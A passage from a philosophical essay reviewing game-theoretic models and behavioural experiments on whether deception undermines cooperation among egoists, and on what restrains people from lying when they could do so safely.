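None of these ratios is near 2. Suppose half of a population is honest, and people judge each other as accurately as in the fourth row. An honest person who trusts those she accepts expects 0.36, slightly more than the 0.33 she would get by trusting nobody. A pretender expects 0.50. Reading each other after a conversation therefore helps people, but not nearly enough to make honesty the better policy for an egoist in a single exchange.

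Honest people could raise the ratio by trusting only those they feel very sure about. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that people are more confident when they are right, so this might help, but not enough at average accuracy. The ratio cannot exceed the odds ratio, and with an odds ratio of 2.19 it reaches 2 only when people accept fewer than one cooperator in six. Even then, honesty would be worthwhile only if almost everyone were honest.

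Greater caution could make honesty more rewarding than cheating if people judged each other as accurately as in the most successful experiment, which had an odds ratio of 4. If they accepted only 10 per cent of cheats and the odds ratio stayed the same, they would accept about 31 per cent of cooperators. They would then accept cooperators about 3.1 times as often as cheats, and honest people would do better than cheats wherever they made up about half the population or more. But if they judged independently, two honest strangers would both trust each other in fewer than one meeting in ten, so people would avoid most cheats by rarely cooperating with anyone they had just met.

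Sparks and colleagues found that participants leaned the other way in practice and predicted cooperation too often. They suggest that this may be sensible if people usually lose more by missing a good partner than by meeting a bad one. With the standard payoffs, people lose the same amount from either mistake in a single exchange, but a good partner may be useful for years. *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation* reports four studies with 962 participants, in which some ignored their partner's signals, some took them at face value, and others weighed them against the partner's reliability or the payoffs. People who take every signal at face value will accept competent pretenders as well as honest partners.

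These rates are not Gauthier's *p* and *q*, and they could understate or overstate how well people tell cooperators from pretenders. Experiments record what people do once, whereas his argument concerns a lasting disposition. Friends and colleagues may judge each other better than laboratory subjects do, because they have years to learn about each other. But a professional swindler would presumably fool more people than student subjects do, and the cheats Rose most needs to recognise are the least likely to volunteer for an experiment.

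For brief dealings between strangers, though, this is the relevant kind of evidence, and it goes against Gauthier's judgement that people are already translucent enough. It also counts against Rosas's theory, because his fair-minded people need the same ratio to prosper and would have to recognise each other from the same faces and promises. Both theories would be more plausible for people who have known each other for a long time, or who can learn from others what a stranger did when he thought he was alone.

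## Whether deceit drives out cooperation: formal models

Rosas argued, without a mathematical model, that faking would end cooperation among egoists. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have modelled much the same problem mathematically, and a permanent collapse of cooperation is one of the less common results. The results differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about what agents can learn about each other and what an agent must give up to mislead another.

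### Readable programs and nervous cheats

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what egoists could achieve if they could read each other completely. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before acting. Suppose Bill's program posts his cap if the other program has exactly the same text, and otherwise keeps it. If Rose submits the same program, both players post their caps. If Bill switches to a program that keeps his cap, the texts no longer match, so Rose's program keeps her cap and Bill gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. Two egoists can therefore cooperate in a single exchange, even with no reputation to protect.

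They could also both submit programs that never post, and neither would gain by changing alone. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, Tennenholtz's result covers a wide range of outcomes, many of them unfair. The matching test is also fragile, because an extra space in Rose's program would make Bill's program treat her as a cheat.

Besides being readable, programs are binding, because the program Rose reads is the one that runs. Without one, Bill could sincerely mean to post his cap and then change his mind. To cheat Rose when using a program, he would have to show her one and run another, which Tennenholtz's rules don't allow.

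Valerio Capraro and Joseph Halpern studied egoists who think they might give themselves away. In their model of "translucent players", Bill plans to post his cap and expects Rose to post hers with probability *b*. He believes that if he decided to keep his instead, there is a chance *a* that she would sense the change and keep hers too. With the standard payoffs, posting is worth 2*b*/3 to him and keeping is worth 1/3 + 2(1 − *a*)*b*/3, so he does at least as well by posting when *ab* ≥ 1/2.

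If Bill plans to cheat instead of cooperate, the chance that Rose posts falls by *ab*. He should cooperate only if that drop is at least 50 percentage points. In the six experiments that Sparks and colleagues combined, people trusted cooperators about 19 points more often than defectors, assuming that they trusted half of the defectors. The best result in any of their own studies, an odds ratio of 4, allows a difference of at most 33 points.

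Capraro and Halpern's model requires only that Bill *believe* he is this readable, and they use it to explain why people in experiments cooperate more when cooperation pays more. The model may well describe a nervous beginner. But an egoist who learned how seldom people caught him would stop cooperating, so this kind of cooperation depends on a mistake that he would benefit from correcting.

### Secret handshakes and their imitators

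Other models replace reasoning with evolution. Agents meet at random and follow fixed rules, and a rule spreads when its followers get higher payoffs than average. The economist Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) uses this approach to explain how a few newcomers could move a population from one stable pattern of behaviour to a better one. The newcomers share a signal, which economists call a *secret handshake*. Nobody else uses it, and sending it does not reduce the sender's payoff. The newcomers cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and treat everyone else as the rest of the population does.

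Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied the idea to a population of defectors. In the cap exchange, defectors get 1/3 from every meeting with each other. If one person in a hundred is a handshaker, handshakers get 2/3 from each other and 1/3 from everyone else, an average of 0.337. The advantage is tiny, but they run no risk, because nobody outside the group gives the sign. Gauthier's constrained maximizers could not start this way, because cheats sometimes fooled them. Wiseman and Yilankaya also let the signal reduce the sender's payoff, which makes it harder for handshakers to gain a foothold. If giving the sign takes 0.01 from each meeting, handshakers do better than the others only once they are more than three in a hundred.

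Sooner or later a mimic appears, who gives the sign and keeps his cap anyway. Suppose that signalling is free again, and that 60 per cent of people are handshakers, 10 per cent are mimics and the rest are ordinary defectors. Handshakers average 0.50, mimics 0.73 and ordinary defectors 0.33, so the mimics multiply. Once they outnumber the handshakers, a handshaker earns less than an ordinary defector. The sign then becomes worthless and everyone defects again, much as Rosas predicts.

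But a new group can appear with a different sign. Wiseman and Yilankaya found that the population can cycle between cooperation and defection. As new types of agent become extremely rare, cooperation occurs on average half the time. The version published in 2001, also called *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, claims only that cooperation occurs some positive fraction of the time. In simulations where new types appeared more often, cooperation could last for long periods. Cooperation was generally more common when exploiting a cooperator brought little extra gain, although in some cases a larger gain led to more cooperation.

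Rosas could reply that cooperation lasts this long only because mimics have to arise by mutation. Rational egoists would see at once that they could give the sign and keep their caps. The handshakers who restart cooperation aren't straightforward maximizers either, since they turn down the extra 1/3 they could get by cheating each other. So the model gives a reason to doubt that lost cooperation stays lost, but only in populations where handshakers keep appearing.

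Goodman (2023), in *The problem of opportunity*, simulated a population with *strong reciprocity*, in which people cooperate and also punish those who don't, even when punishing leaves them worse off. This removed open free riders and kept cooperation high. He then added agents who passed as cooperators and defected when they had tricked a partner into cooperating, and strong reciprocity withstood them too. This supports Rosas's view that cooperation can survive imitators if people have the right motives. The result applies less to egoists, who have no reason to accept a loss to punish a stranger they will never meet again.

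### Preferences that others sometimes see

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya model agents who act rationally on their preferences, whatever those are. A preference spreads if the people who have it get higher payoffs. In each meeting, an agent sees its partner's preferences with a fixed probability *v*, and otherwise learns nothing about them. If *v* is high enough, only outcomes with the highest possible total payoff can be stable. In the cap exchange, that outcome is both people posting.

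Universal defection can be unstable even when *v* is very small. Suppose a few newcomers like to cooperate with their own kind, but do so only when they recognise them. If two newcomers recognise each other, both get 2/3. If only one recognises the other, they get 0 and 1, an average of 1/2. If neither does, both get 1/3. On average, newcomers get 1/3 + *v*/3 from meeting each other, which is more than defectors get for any *v* above zero. Newcomers lose nothing to defectors, because they never mistake one for their own kind.

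This works only if the evidence is conclusive when it comes. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, proved that if the signals are almost uninformative, an outcome like mutual defection is stable however often people receive them. In the experiments on conversation, evidence was common but weak. If cooperators accept 69 per cent of one another and 50 per cent of defectors, they do better by trusting those they accept than by trusting nobody only if they make up at least 42 per cent of the population. A few cooperators entering a population of defectors would therefore lose, and defection would persist. Pardo's result gives Rosas the clearest formal support for a lasting collapse of cooperation.

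Cooperation isn't safe either when *v* is less than 1. Heller and Mohlin, who extended this model, proved that games like the prisoner's dilemma then have no stable state if *v* is also above 0. Rose's situation suggests why. She often can't see what a stranger wants, so she has to accept a small risk that he will cheat. Otherwise a few cheats would stop honest people from dealing with each other. Suppose she accepts a risk of one in twenty. She will then deal with a man who cheats one time in twenty, even when she sees exactly what he is like. He averages 0.683 from honest partners, while honest people average 0.667 from each other, so people like him can spread.

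### Paying for the skill to deceive

Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson complained in 2011 that models of this kind leave out how signals evolve. They wrote that people cannot assume mimicry is impossible when animals and humans so often succeed at it. Heller and Mohlin's main model is meant to fill this gap by letting agents differ in skill as well as in preferences.

A skilled agent gives up some of its payoff and in return sometimes deceives a less skilled partner. When the deceit succeeds, the deceiver sees the partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When the deceit fails, or when the two agents are equally skilled, they see each other's preferences perfectly and each does what suits it best, given what the other will do.

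For each level of skill, Heller and Mohlin divide the payoff an agent gives up to have it by the chance that it deceives an unskilled partner. They call the lowest ratio the *effective cost of deception*. In the prisoner's dilemma, universal cooperation is stable if the gain from cheating a cooperator is no greater than the effective cost. If the gain is greater, no state is stable. With the standard payoffs, the gain is 1/3. A skill that lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 per meeting and works one time in five has a ratio of 0.5, so cooperation is safe from it. If it works two times in five, the ratio is 0.25 and deceivers can invade.

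The table shows the course of such an invasion when the cost is 0.1 and the success rate is two in five. It assumes, as does part of Heller and Mohlin's proof, that deceivers exploit anyone they deceive and otherwise cooperate, including with each other.

| Share of unskilled people | Unskilled person expects | Deceiver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1/2 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
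| 1/10 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Hardly anyone | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The deceivers take over, but they end up with less than everyone had before they arrived, because their skill still reduces their payoffs and hardly anyone is left to deceive. Giving up the skill would leave any one of them worse off, with an expected payoff of only 0.40. Yet they cooperate with each other, because they are too skilled to fool one another. Heller and Mohlin prove that the most skilled agents in any stable population must cooperate among themselves. Otherwise, equally skilled newcomers could do better by using something like a secret handshake.

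Even more skilled agents could then exploit these deceivers. Heller and Mohlin do not work out how the population changes over time when deception takes little effort, but they conjecture that it would cycle endlessly between a state where nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and one where agents differ in skill and cooperate less.

Heller and Mohlin acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the assumption that equally skilled people read each other perfectly. When they relax this assumption, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, however costly deception is. They also assume that the same skill determines how well people deceive and how well they detect deception. If good liars were often bad at spotting other liars, they could not cooperate so safely among themselves.

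Cooperation survives in this model because the people who sustain it are not egoists. They want to post when their partner will post, and to punish a partner who won't. Two egoists would both keep their caps even if they saw each other's preferences perfectly, because keeping would still be better for each of them. The model therefore supports Rosas's claim that cooperation needs something besides egoism, but contradicts his claim that deceit must destroy cooperation whenever intentions can be hidden. It cannot show whether the additional motive has to be concern for others, because the mathematics is the same whether people care about fairness or like to keep agreements.

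Heller and Mohlin's model could describe coercion instead of deception, as a referee pointed out to them. In this version, agents give up some of their payoff to maintain a high social rank. When two meet, the one with higher rank may win a struggle and then dictate what the other does. Cooperation is stable only if the payoff given up for rank, divided by the chance of winning, is at least the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Hampton's slave owner doesn't meet this condition if he can keep control while giving up little.

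Deceivers and victims can coexist permanently in other games. Heller and Mohlin describe a population playing rock-paper-scissors in which skilled players beat unskilled ones, but the payoff they give up to be skilled cancels their winnings. In one example, nearly everyone gives up payoff for the skill, almost nobody is left to exploit, and nearly everyone ends up close to the lowest payoff in the game. Because one player wins what the other loses, the game offers no gains from cooperation that deceit could destroy. Frank's model of the prisoner's dilemma has a stable mixture for a different reason, which is that honest people stop checking their partners when cheats become rare.

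People can also judge a partner by his past behaviour. Heller and Mohlin (2016), in *Observations on Cooperation*, modelled strangers who see a few of each other's past actions. Adding a small number of agents who behave the same way whatever they see made every earlier explanation of how cooperation could last in this setting fail. Heller and Mohlin found another strategy that keeps cooperation stable in many cases. They suggest that later work add deception about past behaviour, which would bring the model closer to the case of Hume's Knave.

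### Deceivers who think further ahead

Rational victims may not learn to expect deceit even when it is common. Heller and Mohlin's explanation is that deceivers tell different stories, so nobody hears enough similar ones to learn which to disbelieve. *A Theory of Deception* instead assumes that people know only in broad terms how others behave. Their knowledge is correct, but they draw the simplest conclusion that fits it. Suppose Rose knows that Bill keeps nine agreements in ten, but not that the one he breaks is always the largest. She may trust him with a large order because she assumes he is equally reliable whatever the size.

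A victim may also be unable to imagine how far ahead the other person is thinking. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with software agents that divide money over twelve rounds. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver believes there are two kinds of sender. Some want to keep a minimum amount and will offer more if the receiver refuses. Others make random offers, so refusing them doesn't lead to better ones.

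A sender that can simulate the receiver's reasoning exploits this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a calculating sender would be very unlikely to make, and so convinces the receiver that its offers are random. It then offers very little, and the receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to produce one series of offers as any other. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

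Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver a way to notice that something was wrong without understanding what. The receiver checks whether the offers look like those of a sender it knows about, and whether its total earnings are about what such a sender should have given it. If no known type fits, it refuses every later offer. The deceptive sender knows how the checks work and passes them for as long as this is profitable. To do so, it has to vary its offers and make some more generous. In the settings the researchers illustrate, the sender's earnings fell by more than 40 per cent relative to the receiver's.

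The checks also raised false alarms. On strict settings, the receiver almost always ended up refusing senders who really were random. Even on the loosest settings, its average earnings from them fell from about 0.5 to 0.4 per round. Some settings doubled what the receiver got from one deceiver, but others cut it by more than half, and no single setting was best against every sender.

An egoist might not be able to use this defence, because in the last round it would accept an offer of 0.1 rather than get nothing. The software refuses such an offer, and the deceiver holds back because it can predict the refusal. Parfit's islander protected herself similarly. The game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and the sender lies about what sort of agent it is, not about a promise to cooperate. But the defence has the same weakness as Rose's tolerance for small risks, because a clever cheat can learn how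 much a victim will overlook and take just that much.

### What decides the outcome

The table compares the main models in terms of the cap exchange. Where it lists nothing as stable, neither universal cooperation nor universal defection can last undisturbed.

| Model | What people learn about a partner | Deceit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | The partner's whole program | Impossible | Cooperation can be stable, and so can defection |
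| Capraro and Halpern | A plan to cheat may show | Free, but may fail | Cooperation lasts while people think they are readable enough |
| Wiseman and Yilankaya | Whether the partner gives a sign | Possible once someone copies the sign | Cycles |
| Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya | The partner's preferences, in some meetings | Not included | Nothing is stable, unless people always or never see preferences |
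| Pardo | Very weak hints about preferences | Not included | Defection is stable |
| Heller and Mohlin | The partner's preferences, unless deceived | Costly | Cooperation is stable if the effective cost is at least 1/3, and otherwise nothing is |
| Frank | Whether the partner is honest, after paying to check | Fails if the partner checks | Stable mixture of honest people and cheats |

The lasting collapse of cooperation that Rosas describes therefore requires signs of character to become almost worthless and stay that way. If new signs keep appearing, or if deceivers lose enough by deceiving people, cooperation can return or may never disappear.

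The cost of deception matters only relative to how often deception works. In Heller and Mohlin's model, if people get better at spotting deceit and halve a deceiver's success rate, the effective cost of deception doubles. If the skill of deceiving costs 0.1, lowering its success rate from two in five to one in five is enough to make cooperation stable.

Checking partners takes effort, and it also sometimes drives away honest ones. Suppose Rose expects ten rounds with an honest partner but drops him after the first because of a false alarm. If she can't replace him, she loses 1/3 in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 3 in all. Being cheated once would leave her only 2/3 worse off than a fair exchange. The false alarm therefore harms her 4.5 times as much as being cheated once, so it would be sensible for her to overlook a good deal of suspicious behaviour.

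The share of sincere people matters most when the evidence of who is sincere is weak. Cooperators who recognize each other by a sign that nobody has copied can spread from a tiny group. People who rely on impressions from a conversation need many others like themselves before trust is worthwhile, so a population that loses most of its sincere members may be unable to recover.

How well the freedom to refuse a partner protects people from cheats depends on who is more convincing. In Myagkov and Orbell's model, everyone claims to be a cooperator, and judges choose partners by how far they believe them. Cheats can be more popular than honest people only if they are more persuasive than honest people and their persuasiveness also exceeds the judges' skill at mind-reading. Honest people could therefore protect themselves by becoming more convincing, even if nobody became better at detecting lies.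 Myagkov and Orbell think cheats had both advantages in their experiment.

A cheat who is refused can also try someone else. Suppose half of all strangers are honest, and honest people accept 80 per cent of other honest people and 20 per cent of cheats. If everyone meets only one stranger, the expected payoff is 0.41 for an honest person and 0.40 for a cheat. If people can keep approaching new strangers without penalty until a cap changes hands, an honest person's expected payoff rises to 0.51, but a cheat's rises to 1 because he eventually finds someone who believes him.

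The cheat needs about ten approaches on average, while an honest person needs between two and three. If each approach reduces the payoff by 0.07, an honest person still gets slightly more than the 1/3 she would get by staying at home, and a cheat gets only 0.30. If each approach reduces it by 0.02, the cheat gets 0.80 and the honest person 0.46. Refusal protects honest people only if it reduces the cheat's payoff enough, either because finding the next victim takes time or because the people who turned him away warn others.

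## What restrains people who could deceive safely

A cheat whose victims never realise what happened has nothing to fear from refusals or warnings. If Bill could cheat Rose in this way and still posts his cap, something other than prudence is keeping him from cheating. Rosas thinks it must be a motive of fairness that people hold for its own sake. This is right only if people have such a motive and nothing else could stop them from cheating. Experimenters have studied both questions by letting people lie for money, or keep money from strangers, when nobody could hold them to account.

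### Lies that harm someone

In *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, Gneezy (2005) put students in pairs. One student, the sender, knew how each of two options would divide some money between the pair. The receiver had to pick an option based only on the sender's message about which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver never learned the amounts, so the sender could lie without the receiver finding out. Other students chose directly between the same divisions, without needing to mislead anyone.

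| What the selfish option does | Senders who lied to get it | Students who chose it openly |
|---|---|---|
| Gains $1, and the other person loses $1 | 36% | 66% |
| Gains $1, and the other person loses $10 | 17% | 42% |
| Gains $10, and the other person loses $10 | 52% | 90% |

When the receiver stood to lose $10 instead of $1, half as many senders lied to gain the same $1. People evidently weigh the harm they do against what they gain, which supports Rosas's claim that they have social preferences. But in every row, many more students took the money openly than lied for it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, only about four to six in ten of those willing to take the money would also lie for it.

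The others may have disliked lying itself or what the lie did to the receiver. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, argue that guilt can account for Gneezy's results. Someone who believes a lie expects more than she is going to get, and a sender may feel bad about letting her down. That guilt would still be concern for another person, so to find out whether people also care about honesty, an experiment has to use lies that have no victim.

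### Lies that nobody can trace

Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi devised a simple way to measure lying when individual liars can't be caught. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. They earned that many units of money, except that a six earned nothing. Nobody can tell whether a person who reports a five is lying, but if far more than a sixth of the group report fives, some of them must be lying.

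*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put all the reports on one scale, where 0 is the average payoff from honest reporting and 1 is the highest payoff available. If people cared only about money, the average report would be 1. The actual average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

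Suppose a hundred people toss a coin in private and earn a dollar for reporting heads. About fifty will see heads. An average report of 0.234 means that about sixty-two will report heads, so about twelve of the fifty who saw tails will have lied, and the other thirty-eight will have given up a dollar they could have had by lying.

Larger sums made almost no difference to what people reported. The most they could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar changed the average report by 0.005 or less. Reports were lower when people reported repeatedly, so practice did not teach them to lie more. In experiments with six possible results, people also claimed the second-best result more often than chance would produce it. Wanting to be believed could explain this, since someone who lied only for money would claim the best result.

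The most dangerous cheat Rosas describes waits for one very large deal and then disappears. $50 is too little to show how many people would resist cheating on a deal that large.

### Is it honesty or kindness?

In most of these experiments, the experimenter pays, so no other participant loses anything when someone lies. A person who cared about others but not about honesty would have little reason to report tails. She might feel sorry for the experimenter, but then she should lie less when a fellow participant has to pay. Abeler and colleagues found almost a dozen studies in which another participant did pay, and people behaved very similarly. This suggests that people hold back because they dislike lying or want to seem honest, rather than out of concern for whoever loses the money.

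Gneezy's results are consistent with this. In his experiment, the person a sender could deceive was also the person who would lose, and he varied the size of that loss. People can care about both honesty and victims, and some situations bring out one concern more than the other.

Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments with more than 1,600 participants to distinguish wanting to be honest from wanting to seem honest. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the better-paying result. When the share of better-paying results in the urn rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the proportion of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. An aversion to lying alone would not produce this increase, because the lie is the same in both cases. But the lie looks less suspicious when better-paying results are more common. If a fifth of the people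 who draw the worse result lie, almost two thirds of those claiming the better one are liars when its share is 10 per cent, compared with about one in eight when its share is 60 per cent.

People also lied less when a computer made the draw, which let the researchers see the true result, even though the researchers didn't know who the participants were. Participants who came to expect more high reports from others did not make more themselves, so they were not just trying to match them. Only two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered fitted every result, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

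The wish to seem honest restrains people least when cheating is safest. Suppose Bill keeps the cap he was supposed to send Rose and tells her it must have been lost in the post. If the post rarely loses anything, she will suspect him, and he may be ashamed even if she can do nothing to him. If it loses one parcel in three, his story sounds plausible, and only a wish to *be* honest will stop him.

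### Excuses

People who dislike lying may still lie for a good cause. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) links the chance to benefit a charity with more lying. Concern for the hungry likewise gave the woman buying grain for the famine a reason to cheat the merchant. A social preference can therefore encourage deception as well as restrain it, depending on whom the person cares about.

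People may also lie more when they don't have to tell the lie themselves. In a version of the die task reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), participants could earn up to 60 cents over ten rolls, and they were more dishonest when they could hand the reporting to a machine. The money at stake was the same whoever made the report, so this is further evidence that people object to lying itself and not only to its results.

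However, findings about what makes people lie more or less call for some caution. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examines 286 statistical tests from 99 articles and estimates that few of the findings would replicate. Of the 61 articles with several tests, 11 had results that looked too good to be true. *Dishonesty and justifications*, which studies a second roll of the die, finds that apparently unimportant features of an experiment can change how much people lie. The average in the 90 studies is more reliable because it comes from raw reports in many countries and does not depend on the success of any one manipulation.

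### Generosity to strangers

Rosas takes his evidence for social preferences mainly from games in which people share money with strangers. In a *dictator game*, one person decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. Dictators give away 28 cents of each dollar on average, according to a survey that Abeler and colleagues cite. In a *trust game*, the first player hands money to the second, who can keep all of it. Second players give up 38 cents of each dollar. Their position is close to Bill's once Rose's cap has arrived.

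The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis think people behave this way because many of them really do care about fairness and others' welfare, and will make sacrifices for them even when the encounter is anonymous and nobody will repay them. They think these motives arose partly because more cooperative groups did better in competition with other groups.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West dispute the evidence from public-goods games, such as Gauthier's example of ten community members who could each pay for something that benefited everyone. They suspect that many people contribute because they misunderstand how to make money. With Claire El Mouden, they tested this by having people play with computers, which have no welfare to care about. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), they report that players fell into the same types as when they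 play with people, and that those who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeats the test with 845 participants. Each belonged to a group of four and had 20 units of money. Each unit that a participant contributed paid 0.4 units to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give. They did this once with people as the other members and once with computers that contributed at random.

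| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Gave more when the others gave more | 76% | 69% |
| Never gave anything | 10% | 17% |

Someone who wanted to be fair to people and understood the game would match what other people gave and give nothing to a computer. Only 61 of the 845, or 7 per cent, did this. Almost two thirds matched the contributions of both people and computers.

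*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replied that better training removes most of the confusion. After such training, its participants gave significantly more to people than to computers. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that in one of its experiments, 74 per cent of participants still gave the wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) adds that the first study had no comparison group with the usual amount of training, and that its participants still gave the computers a good deal.

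Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, took a more direct approach. They told 45 students that they would earn most by giving nothing, whatever the others did, and explained why. These students still gave 8.0 of their 20 points on average, compared with 9.2 among 48 students who had only the usual instructions. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only a fall of about 3.8 points or more. Even so, two thirds of the students who were told how to earn most chose to give more the more others gave.

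Contributions usually fall as people repeat the game. Binmore cites two surveys in which about 90 per cent of participants ended up giving nothing. One explanation is that fair-minded people become disappointed in the others and stop contributing. Another is that confused people discover they are losing money. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West) compared the rates of decline in 237 games and found that learning from one's own payoffs fitted them best. *Self-interested learning is more important* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reached a similar conclusion by separating what 616 participants learned about their own earnings from what they learned about one another.

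Confusion probably accounts for much of the giving in these games, and their results cannot show how common fair-minded people are. Confusion explains giving in the dictator game less well, because players can easily see that giving money away leaves them with less. So the evidence supports Rosas's premise that some people have social preferences, but gives less reason to think that these preferences are common or strong.

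Wang and colleagues suggest that people may also give to computers because they are following a social norm, not only out of confusion or concern for others. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* is consistent with this explanation. Its participants did not give significantly more when each contribution did the others more good, and fewer than 3 per cent said that they had not fully understood the task. A larger benefit to others gives someone who cares about their welfare more reason to give, but not someone who just thinks that one ought to put in a decent share.

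### Generosity as a safe bet

Even if some people are generous when it doesn't benefit them, their generosity may have evolved because it used to. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) starts from the fact that nobody can be sure of never meeting a stranger again. Someone who mistakes a one-off encounter for the start of a relationship may lose a little, but someone who makes the opposite mistake may lose a valuable partner.

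Suppose cooperating means giving up *c* to provide a benefit of 3*c*, and that the partner will cooperate until cheated. Cheating saves *c* today. If there is a probability *e* that the two will in fact go on dealing, for *n* rounds on average, it also forfeits 2*c* in each of the other *n* − 1 rounds. Cooperation is therefore the better bet when

*e* > 1/[2(*n* − 1)].

The chance of meeting again has to exceed 12.5 per cent for relationships of five rounds and 5.6 per cent for relationships of ten. With the standard payoffs, where the benefit of cooperating is only twice the sacrifice, it has to exceed 11 per cent for ten rounds.

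Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Half the encounters were one-time and half were repeated, and each agent saw an imperfect clue about which kind it was in. The agents interpreted the clue as accurately as possible. At first they defected whenever they thought an encounter was one-time, but their willingness to cooperate in those cases could evolve.

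Agents evolved to cooperate even with partners they believed they would meet only once, when that belief was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong 16 per cent of the time, they cooperated in 87 per cent of these encounters if relationships averaged five rounds, and in 96 per cent if they averaged ten. When it was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, they still cooperated in 47 per cent of these encounters if relationships averaged ten rounds. The agents could not build a reputation with third parties, and there was no competition between groups.

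A rational egoist who knew these odds would often cooperate too, since it is the better bet. But in a laboratory where the experimenter guarantees that the partners will never meet, the egoist would take the money, while an evolved human might still feel like sharing it because that feeling served his ancestors well on average.

Such a person may simply want the stranger to do well, even though this motive evolved because generous ancestors benefited from lasting relationships. Calling the person selfish in disguise confuses the cause of a motive with its content, as Joyce accused Alexander of doing. Delton and colleagues themselves think selection may have produced generosity that people feel even when they see nothing to gain. Their model competes with Bowles and Gintis's account of where social preferences came from, but it leaves open whether people have them.

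A second set of simulations shows how little cooperative behaviour reveals about motive. This time the agents always defected if they believed they would not meet a partner again, but they evolved to need a lot of evidence before believing this. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of one-time encounters and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. These agents act only for their own future benefit, and they overestimate their chance of meeting a partner again. An observer would see much the same generosity from them as from agents who had come to value cooperation itself.

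Delton and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to secrecy, because nobody can be certain of going unobserved either. Hume's Knave can lose by cheating even when discovery is unlikely, so selection could have made people reluctant to cheat even when they feel fairly safe. Unlike Rosas's account of how fairness evolved, this explanation doesn't require people to read each other's character.

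### Could anything replace fairness?

Once Rose's cap is in his hall, Bill gains 1/3 by keeping his own. He will send it anyway if he cares enough about her welfare, or if treating her unfairly would bother him more than losing 1/3.

A preference for honesty is not a social preference by Rosas's definition, because people can act on it when there is no one to treat well or badly. Someone who preferred honesty but cared nothing for other people would be a counterexample to his claim that agents without social preferences deceive whenever it is profitable. He could answer that such a person dislikes lying because they have learned to treat people fairly. That may be how they acquired the dislike, but it would not mean that they care about fairness when they report a coin toss truthfully.

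An aversion to lying prevents deliberate tricks, but it isn't enough to make people cooperate. Suppose Bill hates to lie but would feel free to change his mind after Rose's cap arrived. If he knows this about himself, then like Gauthier's farmer he can't honestly promise anything, so there will be no exchange. If he doesn't know it, he will promise sincerely and then cheat her. For the exchange to take place, Bill must also want to keep his promise after making it. The experiments with coins and dice cannot show whether people want this, because the facts in those experiments are settled before anyone speaks.

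A binding rule fills this gap. If Bill keeps his agreements, as a constrained maximizer does, he can promise honestly and Rose will get her cap, even if he doesn't care about her or mind lying. A perfectly clear-headed egoist may be unable to keep to the rule when he sees that he would gain by breaking it. But the people who shared with computers apparently followed some rule, or made some mistake, without asking who would benefit.

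Each of these motives can hold back a person who could deceive safely, and two of them don't depend on caring about others. But people with these motives still earn less than a successful cheat. Like fairness, honesty and rule-keeping would therefore need reliable signs of character, disadvantages to deceiving, or long relationships in order to spread.

The differences between these restraints are clearer in cases of coercion. Hampton's slave owner can tell the truth all his life and keep every agreement he makes with his equals. An aversion to lying gives him no reason to free his slaves, and neither does a rule about keeping agreements, as long as he has made none with them. He would have to follow a rule against taking advantage of people, such as Gauthier's proviso, even though he gains more from slavery. Otherwise he would have to care what happens to his slaves, or care about treating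 them fairly.
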